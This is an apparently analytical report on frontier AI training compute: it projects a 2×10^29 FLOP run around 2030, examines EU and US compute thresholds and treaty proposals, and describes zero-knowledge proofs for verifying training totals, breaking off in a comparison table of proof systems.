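When Epoch AI made its projection, the largest known runs used around 5×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about ten times as much a year later, so compute can now grow more slowly than projected and still reach 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030.

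### Why the run might be smaller or later

Training compute has to grow about 3.3× a year to get from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to 2×10^29 by mid-2030. At the historical 5× a year, it would reach 1.6×10^30 by then. At 2.5× a year, the growth rate of chip sales, it would reach only 5×10^28, a factor of 32 lower. The faster rate would pass 2×10^29 in the spring of 2029 and the slower one in early 2032, about three years later.

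One reason to expect slower growth is that runs can't keep getting longer. A developer that wants a model ready by a certain date can start earlier and compute for longer, but then it has to commit to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve by about 3× a year and the performance of hardware per dollar by 1.35×, which makes 4.05× together. Starting L years before the deadline therefore gives useful compute in proportion to

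L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in both rates gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4× a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

Losing this source of growth would not by itself rule out the 2030 run. Dividing the fivefold trend by 1.4 leaves 3.6× a year, still above the 3.3× required. Developers can also compensate by using more chips. If frontier runs now last about two months, they could become four times as long before reaching the limit.

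Construction times are a more general worry. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year between planning and deployment:

| Compute investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
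| $10–30 billion | build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow the whole sequence. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster that would arrive around 2030 on the current trend arrives around 2035 instead. According to the essay, a developer could still grow its training runs by 5× a year for another year or two if it gave training a larger share of its chips.

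Events since then count somewhat against this argument. The essay estimated from OpenAI's spending that its compute stock was growing 2.2× a year, but OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The essay also expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, whereas Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of construction. Epoch AI also finds that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Chip factories still take four to five years, so a new one would have to be under way already to supply chips for a run in 2030.

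Funding may limit training runs before construction capacity does. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, extrapolates the cost of the largest training systems from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, the last figure is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4× a year. The 2028 system could do about 5×10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and at that growth rate, training compute would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in 2032.

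But the $770 billion system is far larger than the 2030 run requires. Under the post's assumptions of 40% utilization and three and a half months of training, it would perform about 7×10^29 FLOP. A system for 2×10^29 FLOP would cost about $220 billion, close to the $200 billion that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve that cost. Commenters add that chip makers' profit margins could shrink. The author replies that this would save less than three of the 22 years that the next 2,000-fold increase would take, but the 2030 run needs only a fourfold increase, so saving even two years would be plenty.

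The growth of chip sales isn't a hard limit on the 2030 run either. The makers listed in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* sold a total of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales keep growing by 2.5× a year, cumulative sales will reach about 860 million by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year already, almost 1% of the world's output, and sustaining that growth in sales would raise it to about $8 trillion in 2030. If spending instead stays flat after 2026 and only performance per dollar improves, by its recent 49% a year, cumulative sales would still reach about 330 million. A six-month run in 8-bit arithmetic needs about 16 million, or 5% of them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a frontier run takes up about 2.5% of installed capacity, so a developer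 would need about twice that share.

The effect of scarce text is harder to assess. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. The usual reply is that models can generate more, but Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a developer would need about as much compute to generate good enough data as to train on it. If a rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European guidelines do, a shortage of text could therefore raise a model's official total.

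*Slowdown After 2028* also questions whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only draws out those from pretraining. It cites a study in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one or a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. If reinforcement learning has such a ceiling, developers will have less reason to pay for very large runs once training text runs short. No such ceiling has visibly slowed progress yet. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

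Together, these arguments make five more years of fivefold annual growth unlikely, but they are much weaker against a run of 2×10^29 FLOP. A date for that run between 2029 and 2032 seems reasonable, provided at least one developer still wants to put so much of its compute into a single model.

### Chips, power and sites

The number of chips depends on how long the run lasts and on the number format. At 40% utilization, the 2030 run would need:

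| Length | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 million | 96 million |
| 6 months | 16 million | 32 million |
| 9 months | 11 million | 21 million |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running in data centres. Completing the projected run in six months with 8-bit arithmetic would have required all the chips that were running. It would take nearly 11 sites the size of Colossus 2, the largest today with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or four to five sites of the size projected for Hyperion in 2028. A nine-month run would need about seven sites the size of Colossus 2 or three the size of Hyperion.

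With chips four times as efficient as the H100, the six-month run would draw about 7 GW and the nine-month run about 4.5 GW. The longer run might therefore just fit on one of the 5 GW campuses that Epoch AI considered possible by 2030, while the shorter one would probably need at least two sites. The capacity of the largest data centre has recently doubled every seven months, and if that continued, a single site would have 16 million H100-equivalents before the end of 2028. Current plans are below this trend, which would reach about 6 million by January 2028, when Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

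Distance between sites is not a major obstacle, and Google has already trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. Each site can process its part of a batch separately, and the sites only have to combine their results once per batch. In a six-month run with 14 million batches, a batch takes 1.2 seconds on average. Epoch AI assumed a fibre ring of 11,000 km connecting data centres across the United States, which adds 0.11 seconds of travel time. Exchanging the data would take another 0.03 to 0.16 seconds at the 4 to 20 petabits per second that Epoch AI expects to be achievable. Communication would take up between an eighth and a quarter of the run, or less if the chips keep computing during the exchange. The links would need far more capacity than a single 2024 network switch, which handles 51 terabits per second and would need almost 13 seconds per batch.

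### Parameters, tokens and checkpoints

The Chinchilla rule also fixes the size of the model. With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, and the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². The number of parameters is therefore

N = √(C / 120)

The size of a checkpoint depends on how many bytes the developer stores for each parameter. Developers commonly store 14: two for the 16-bit weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. They can use fewer, but 14 is a reasonable assumption for comparing runs.

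| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 4 TB |
| 10^26 | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion | 13 TB |
| 5×10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 29 TB |
| 2×10^29 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 570 TB |

Compute grows 20,000-fold from the first row to the last, but the checkpoint grows only 141-fold, which is the square root of 20,000. This is because a developer following the rule splits every increase in compute equally between a larger model and more data, and the checkpoint stores only the model. The compute in each training step grows much faster than the checkpoint. With 60 million tokens in a batch, one step of the 2030 run would take about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of all the compute used to train GPT-3.

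The square-root rule holds only if the number of tokens per parameter stays constant and the model uses every parameter for every token. In practice, both vary. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter worked best for its data at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, and developers often use more, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. For a given amount of compute, quadrupling the tokens per parameter halves the size of the model and its checkpoint.

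Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models have the opposite effect, because a checkpoint has to contain all the parameters and not just the active ones. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements from January 2025 which suggest that a model with one in 8 parameters active does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with one in 32 active with about six times as many. Applied to Meta's 40 tokens, that makes 120 and 240. For the 2030 run, the possibilities look like this:

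| Model | Active parameters | All parameters | Tokens | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 41 trillion | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 570 TB |
| Dense, 40 tokens per parameter | 29 trillion | 29 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 400 TB |
| One in 8 active, 120 tokens per active parameter | 17 trillion | 130 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1,900 TB |
| One in 32 active, 240 tokens per active parameter | 12 trillion | 380 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 5,300 TB |
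| Dense, no more than 500 trillion tokens | 67 trillion | 67 trillion | 500 trillion | 930 TB |

The sparsest model has a checkpoint about nine times as large as that of the dense model in the first row, and it needs more than five times as much data as all the text on the indexed web. Training on the same text about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much text, according to a 2023 study that the post cites, but much of the web's text is too poor to use. The token counts for sparse models are also extrapolated from far smaller training runs, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

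The last row covers a developer that has run out of data but keeps adding compute. The extra compute can only go into a larger model, so the checkpoint grows in proportion to compute instead of its square root. Ten times the compute would make the checkpoint ten times as large, compared with 3.2 times under the Chinchilla rule. Reinforcement learning would make the checkpoint smaller for the same total compute, because it adds no parameters. If reinforcement learning used half of the 2×10^29 FLOP, the remaining 10^29 would be enough to pretrain a dense model with 29 trillion parameters and a 400 TB checkpoint.

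## Legal thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The 2030 run would be 20,000 times the European Union's compute threshold and 2,000 times the main American one. Both thresholds date from 2023, when the largest known run was GPT-4, at about 2×10^25 FLOP. The European threshold was already slightly below GPT-4's compute, while the American one was about five times higher than GPT-4's.

### The European presumption at 10^25

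The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

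The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. They don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission intends to enforce the Act on this reading. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. In practice the guidelines divide it up like this:

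| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training the parent model in distillation |
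| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The rules are more lenient for distillation. If Meta's 405B model had generated a trillion tokens of private training text for the 8B model, generating it would have added about 8×10^23 FLOP to the 8B model's total, more than its own pretraining took. The 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the 405B model would not have counted toward that total.

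These rules classify operations by purpose, but a chip performs the same multiplications for a failed experiment as for a final run. A verifier with a perfect count of every operation in a data centre would still need to find out what each job was for. The rule on recomputation also allows a developer to correctly report 6ND operations when its chips performed 8ND.

Providers may estimate training compute from the model or from the chips used to train it, but they must count operations in all number formats equally and record their assumptions. Because the guidelines accept an error of 30%, a provider whose best estimate is 9.9×10^24 FLOP can in good faith treat its model as below the 10^25 threshold even if the true total is almost 1.3×10^25.

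A provider must estimate its training compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking compute for the rest of the model's life, since its own later training adds to the same total. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it.

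The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards don't support the argument. The provider can instead show that the model isn't among the most advanced, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 18% of V3's compute, so an outside company that did the same would be well below that threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet it.

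Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an account of an internal note. But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The AI Omnibus, the Act's first substantive amendment, followed in July and did not change the timetable for general-purpose models' duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. In September,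 *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 FLOP threshold as in force, and the Commission does not appear to have formally proposed another since.

### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. A separate hardware test applied to clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That speed corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 35% utilization, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days. Colossus 2 is now about 15 times as large as such a cluster.

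President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no other federal threshold appears to have replaced it. Several states have used the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations count, so a developer can't avoid the law by switching to an integer format. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Unlike the European guidelines, the definition does not mention synthetic data.

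SB 53 adds a revenue test. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or $160 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A start-up could therefore train a frontier model with investors' money and not have to publish a framework, because its revenue is below $500 million.

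New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California in combining the 10^26 threshold with a $500 million revenue test. Illinois' SB 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

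### How a fixed line ages

At 5× a year, the largest run grows tenfold in log(10)/log(5) ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The same rate puts a factor of 100 between the frontier and a fixed line in less than three years. Dividing some of the largest runs by the two thresholds shows how far this has gone:

| Run | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
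| Grok 3, February 2025 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 50 | 5 |
| The 2030 run | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Epoch AI's published list, which runs to around mid-2025, has 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Of the 33, only Grok 3 and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's later estimate is above 10^26. With that revision and the addition of Grok 4, three models have public estimates above 10^26, or four with Claude Opus 4. The true numbers are probably higher by now, but nobody seems to have published a complete count.

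Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will grow. It combines the expected size of the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and how compute has been distributed among those models in the past. The last column gives the projected number of models released in 2030 alone that will have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

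| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Near the largest run, 2030 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

These counts combine a model with its post-trained versions, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one. They also leave out models that are not notable, which matters more as the frontier moves further from the threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered only 156 of them notable.

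The median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but outsiders could identify only three or four by then. Developers may not have disclosed the others, or growth may have been slower than projected. Shifting the projection for the American threshold of 10^26 to earlier dates gives a rough projection for the European threshold of 10^25. The 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 nearly match the 30 that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 about 18 months later. If that lag holds, more than 200 models will be above 10^25 around mid-2028.

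The largest data centres can now perform enough computation to cross both thresholds within days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, using 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate it would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours and 10^26 in about six days. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that monthly number by the end of 2026 and Fairwater Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. The Wisconsin site would then reach the European threshold in an hour and a half and the American one in 15 hours.

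This makes the European rule on early estimates more important. If a provider gave notice only after crossing the threshold, the Atlanta site could perform another 2×10^26 FLOP during the two weeks that the Act allows.

### Lines tied to the largest run

A regulator could instead cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. This threshold would have been 5×10^25 FLOP when Grok 4 came out, and the largest run in 2030 would raise it to 2×10^28. In the median scenario, the number of new models above it would stay manageable, at 11 in 2030. But this number is no easier to predict than the number above a fixed threshold. The aggressive scenario has almost 19 times as many models above the relative threshold as the conservative one, compared with about nine times as many above 10^26 FLOP.

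A relative threshold requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run. If Grok 4 used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the threshold in July 2025 should have been 10^26 FLOP, and Llama 4 Behemoth would have been clearly below it instead of just above. Developers would also have trouble planning, since a competitor's run could move the threshold while their own models were in training. The regulator could solve this by announcing a figure once a year, but frontier training compute could grow up to fivefold before the next announcement.

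Whether a compute threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold meant to identify them has to rise as those models improve. If a regulator is worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, which implies that 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieve as much as 2.7×10^26 did in 2023. In 2030, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would exempt a model trained with 900 times as much compute as GPT-4.

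*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes third-party audits of AI developers, leaves compute out of its basic definition and calls a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best model of a year ago used about a fifth as much compute as today's largest, and better methods now let a developer match its performance with a third of that compute. At current rates, the definition would therefore cover training runs about a fifteenth the size of the largest, while a threshold set at a tenth would miss them. But nobody can measure a model's performance until the model exists, and the result depends on the tests used.

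### Treaty proposals from 10^24 to 10^27

The laws described so far attach duties to large training runs. Proposals for international agreements would also prohibit some runs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals and found that four specify thresholds. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), would build limits into the chips. The other two, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025), would prohibit runs above a higher threshold and require licences for smaller ones.

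| Proposal | Prohibits | Monitors or licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Monitors training above 10^22 FLOP and computing capacity above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10^25 FLOP | No lower line |
| Miotti and colleagues | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speed above 10^19 FLOP/s | Licenses training above 10^25 FLOP, speed above 10^17 FLOP/s and modifications that increase capabilities |
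| Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speed above 10^20 FLOP/s | Licenses training above 10^25 FLOP and speed above 10^18 FLOP/s |

Google's 2022 training run for PaLM used more compute than Scher and colleagues would allow, and their proposal would permit GPT-3 only under monitoring. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds both their limit and Al Ramiah's. Under the other two proposals, Grok 4 would have required a licence, and the 2030 run would exceed the prohibition threshold by a factor of 200. The speed limits are also low by current standards. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, licensing would begin at about 100 chips under *A Narrow Path* and 1,000 under *Keep the Future Human*.

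A low limit needs much more thorough enforcement, because even a small hidden data centre can break it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. At 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in 33 days and 10^27 in nine years. A treaty that prohibits only runs above 10^27 can therefore tolerate some undiscovered sites of that size, while the other two proposals with prohibitions cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one of that size could reach 10^27 in 11 months.

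### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, calls current thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before, because developers have found better data and training methods. A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute on each answer, and the thresholds don't include that compute. If lawmakers still want to use compute, Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does and a broader index of risk.

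Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter, because a regulator can't evaluate every model thoroughly. Training compute correlates with capabilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. Heim and Koessler would use it to decide which developers must notify the regulator and undergo further scrutiny, but would base decisions about safeguards on evaluations of the models themselves. Much of Hooker's criticism doesn't apply to this limited use, since a first filter can flag some harmless models as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one.

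Epoch AI had to guess the compute of many closed models on its list of large models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the guesses were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Since the training compute of the tested models differed by a factor of more than 50, this shows a close correlation between scores and compute, but not one precise enough to settle cases near a threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, while the guess from its scores was 1.5×10^25. The test also included only fairly recent models without reasoning training. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may depend on compute differently.

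The thresholds start to miss capable reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests. R1 took a total of 4.0×10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the European threshold, whereas Epoch AI believes that o1 exceeded it. GPT-4.5 is probably above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while GPT-5, the better model, could be below it.

The European guidelines and SB 53 both count compute used for reinforcement learning, so if developers continue to expand it, some future reasoning models will cross the thresholds for that reason alone. Neither counts the compute a model uses to think through a user's question. Ansari discusses a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to stay below a training threshold: using more compute at inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing one.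 In Ansari's illustration, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP of training and heavy inference to achieve what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. That hundredfold reduction is an assumption and probably does not apply to every task.

The filter argument is therefore stronger in Europe than in the American states. The Commission can designate a model like R1 despite its low training compute, and a provider can contest the classification of a harmless model above the threshold. SB 53 has no comparable way to cover a developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP. However, its main duties apply to companies, so a developer that has trained one frontier model and meets the revenue test needs a risk framework even if its best later models use less compute. The case for keeping a compute threshold is still fairly strong, mainly because no other measure is available before training starts, but reasoning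 models have made it unsafe to treat every model below the threshold as low-risk.

### Self-reported totals

All these laws depend on totals that developers calculate themselves, and the state laws also leave developers to determine whether they have crossed 10^26. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari finds that neither the EU, the former American order nor the UK's voluntary scheme established an independent technical way to check a reported total. They also had no way to determine whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs or had avoided a threshold by distilling a model, fine-tuning one or splitting its training between providers.

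The European Commission has the strongest powers to question a compute figure. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It can also demand documents from them, punish false or misleading answers and evaluate a model itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes requests about safety, security, copyright and training data, but mentions none about compute totals.

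Documents can show that a provider's figures contradict one another, but they are much less useful for finding an undeclared run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use only about 0.2% of the computation that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform in 90 days at 35% utilization. Evaluating the finished model wouldn't reliably reveal such a run either, because performance is only a loose indicator of training compute.

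Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see confidential company records, including those on compute allocation. They divide audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They believe the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

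## Recording, proving or counting every operation

The most literal way to check a compute total would be to log every operation and count the entries. Even at one byte per entry, which is too little to hold a 16-bit number, GPT-3's log would fill about 310 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). The log of a 10^25 FLOP run would fill 10,000 zettabytes, and the log of the 2030 run would fill 200 million. The world creates or copies around 200 zettabytes of data a year, by rough industry estimates, and keeps only a small part of it.

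A log of every operation in GPT-2's training would already have filled about 2 zettabytes in 2019, or 100 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Even a single chip performs operations too fast to log them all. An H100 in training performs about 400 trillion operations a second, while its memory can move only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Logging one byte per operation would therefore take about 120 times the chip's memory bandwidth, however short the run. Since logging every operation was never feasible, the growth of training runs hasn't deprived verifiers of a method they once had.

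Most of the log would be redundant anyway, because the starting weights, the data, the settings and the order of the arithmetic determine every later number. A verifier might therefore cover every operation with far less data by requiring a mathematical proof of the results, checking each matrix multiplication with a shortcut, or counting operations inside the chip.

### How a proof of training works

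A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In a proof of training, the statement is that certain weights result from running a declared procedure on a certain dataset, and both the weights and the dataset can stay secret.

The prover first rewrites a training step as equations between whole numbers. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe how this works for the forward pass. The prover multiplies every weight and intermediate value by a fixed scale, rounds it to an integer, and calculates modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Matrix products and additions translate directly into equations. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. A full training step also needs equations for the backward pass and for the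 update of each weight, which in the simplest case is

w_new = w_old − η × g

where g is the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training calls for) and η is the learning rate.

The numbers must stay small enough not to wrap around p, because a wrong result could otherwise satisfy an equation modulo p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for running language models, uses a prime just below 2^31. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room for larger sums.

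Next, the prover makes a polynomial commitment to the weights, the data and the intermediate values. Like a plain hash, it prevents the prover from changing these numbers afterwards, but it also lets the prover show later what a particular weighted sum of them is without revealing the numbers.

The verifier can now check a whole matrix product C = AB with one equation. It picks random weights u for the rows and v for the columns, and the product is almost certainly right if

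Σ u_i v_j C_ij = Σ_k (Σ_i u_i A_ik) × (Σ_j v_j B_kj)

The right-hand side adds up n terms, one for each k. In a procedure called sumcheck, the prover and verifier halve the number of terms in each round, using a new random number from the verifier each time. After 14 rounds, a sum of 16,384 terms is reduced to a weighted sum of A's entries multiplied by a weighted sum of B's, which the prover can confirm from its commitments. A false claim passes only if a random number happens to be one of the few values that hide the error, and Solberg's system draws each number from about 2^124 possibilities. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the prover can link the checks back to the training data.

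Sumcheck saves a lot of storage because the prover never commits to the individual multiplications inside a matrix product. When Solberg's system proves what a 32-billion-parameter model did with 16,384 tokens, it commits to about 6×10^11 numbers. The model performs more than 10^15 operations on those tokens, at least 1,700 for each committed number. The committed numbers still take up a few terabytes, too much for the machine's memory, so the system handles one layer at a time and recalculates values when it needs them again.

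One proof per training step would leave the verifier with more than a million proofs for a run like Llama 3.1 405B. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this with recursion. Its system, Kaizen, proves for each step that the arithmetic is right and that the previous step's proof passed verification. The prover still has to prove every step, but the last proof covers the whole run, and neither its size nor the time to check it depends on the number of steps.

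The starting weights need their own proof. Otherwise a prover could train a model in secret, present the resulting weights as untrained, and prove only the last part of the training.

### What the experiments have reached

Kaizen is still the best-known proof of complete training steps. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. Proving one step took 15 minutes, 24 times faster than with generic recursive proofs. The proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to check. If the images were 32 by 32 pixels, the usual size for this version of the network, each step took about 1.5×10^10 FLOP, so Kaizen proved about 16 million FLOP a second. At that speed, a single machine would need about 20 billion years to prove a 10^25 FLOP run.

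Reports of an earlier system, zkDL, give different model sizes. IACR (2023), a cryptography association, lists under a minute per step and less than 20 kB of proof for a model with 200 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for a model with 10 million parameters.

Work on language models has mostly avoided proving the full training step. VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and changes only small added matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one such step on a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which also limits training to small added matrices, reports 16.8 seconds for a step of 2,048 tokens. Its method recursively combines step proofs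 of 220 kB each into a final proof of 4.1 MB.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The auditor can learn something about the model's quality this way, but nothing about how much compute was used to train it, because the proof does not cover training. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

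The fastest recent systems prove inference. FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic partners, does so for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Computation proved | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | one training step, 16 images | 10 million | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB |
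| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | forward pass, 512 tokens | 1.3 billion | 59 seconds | 17 MiB |
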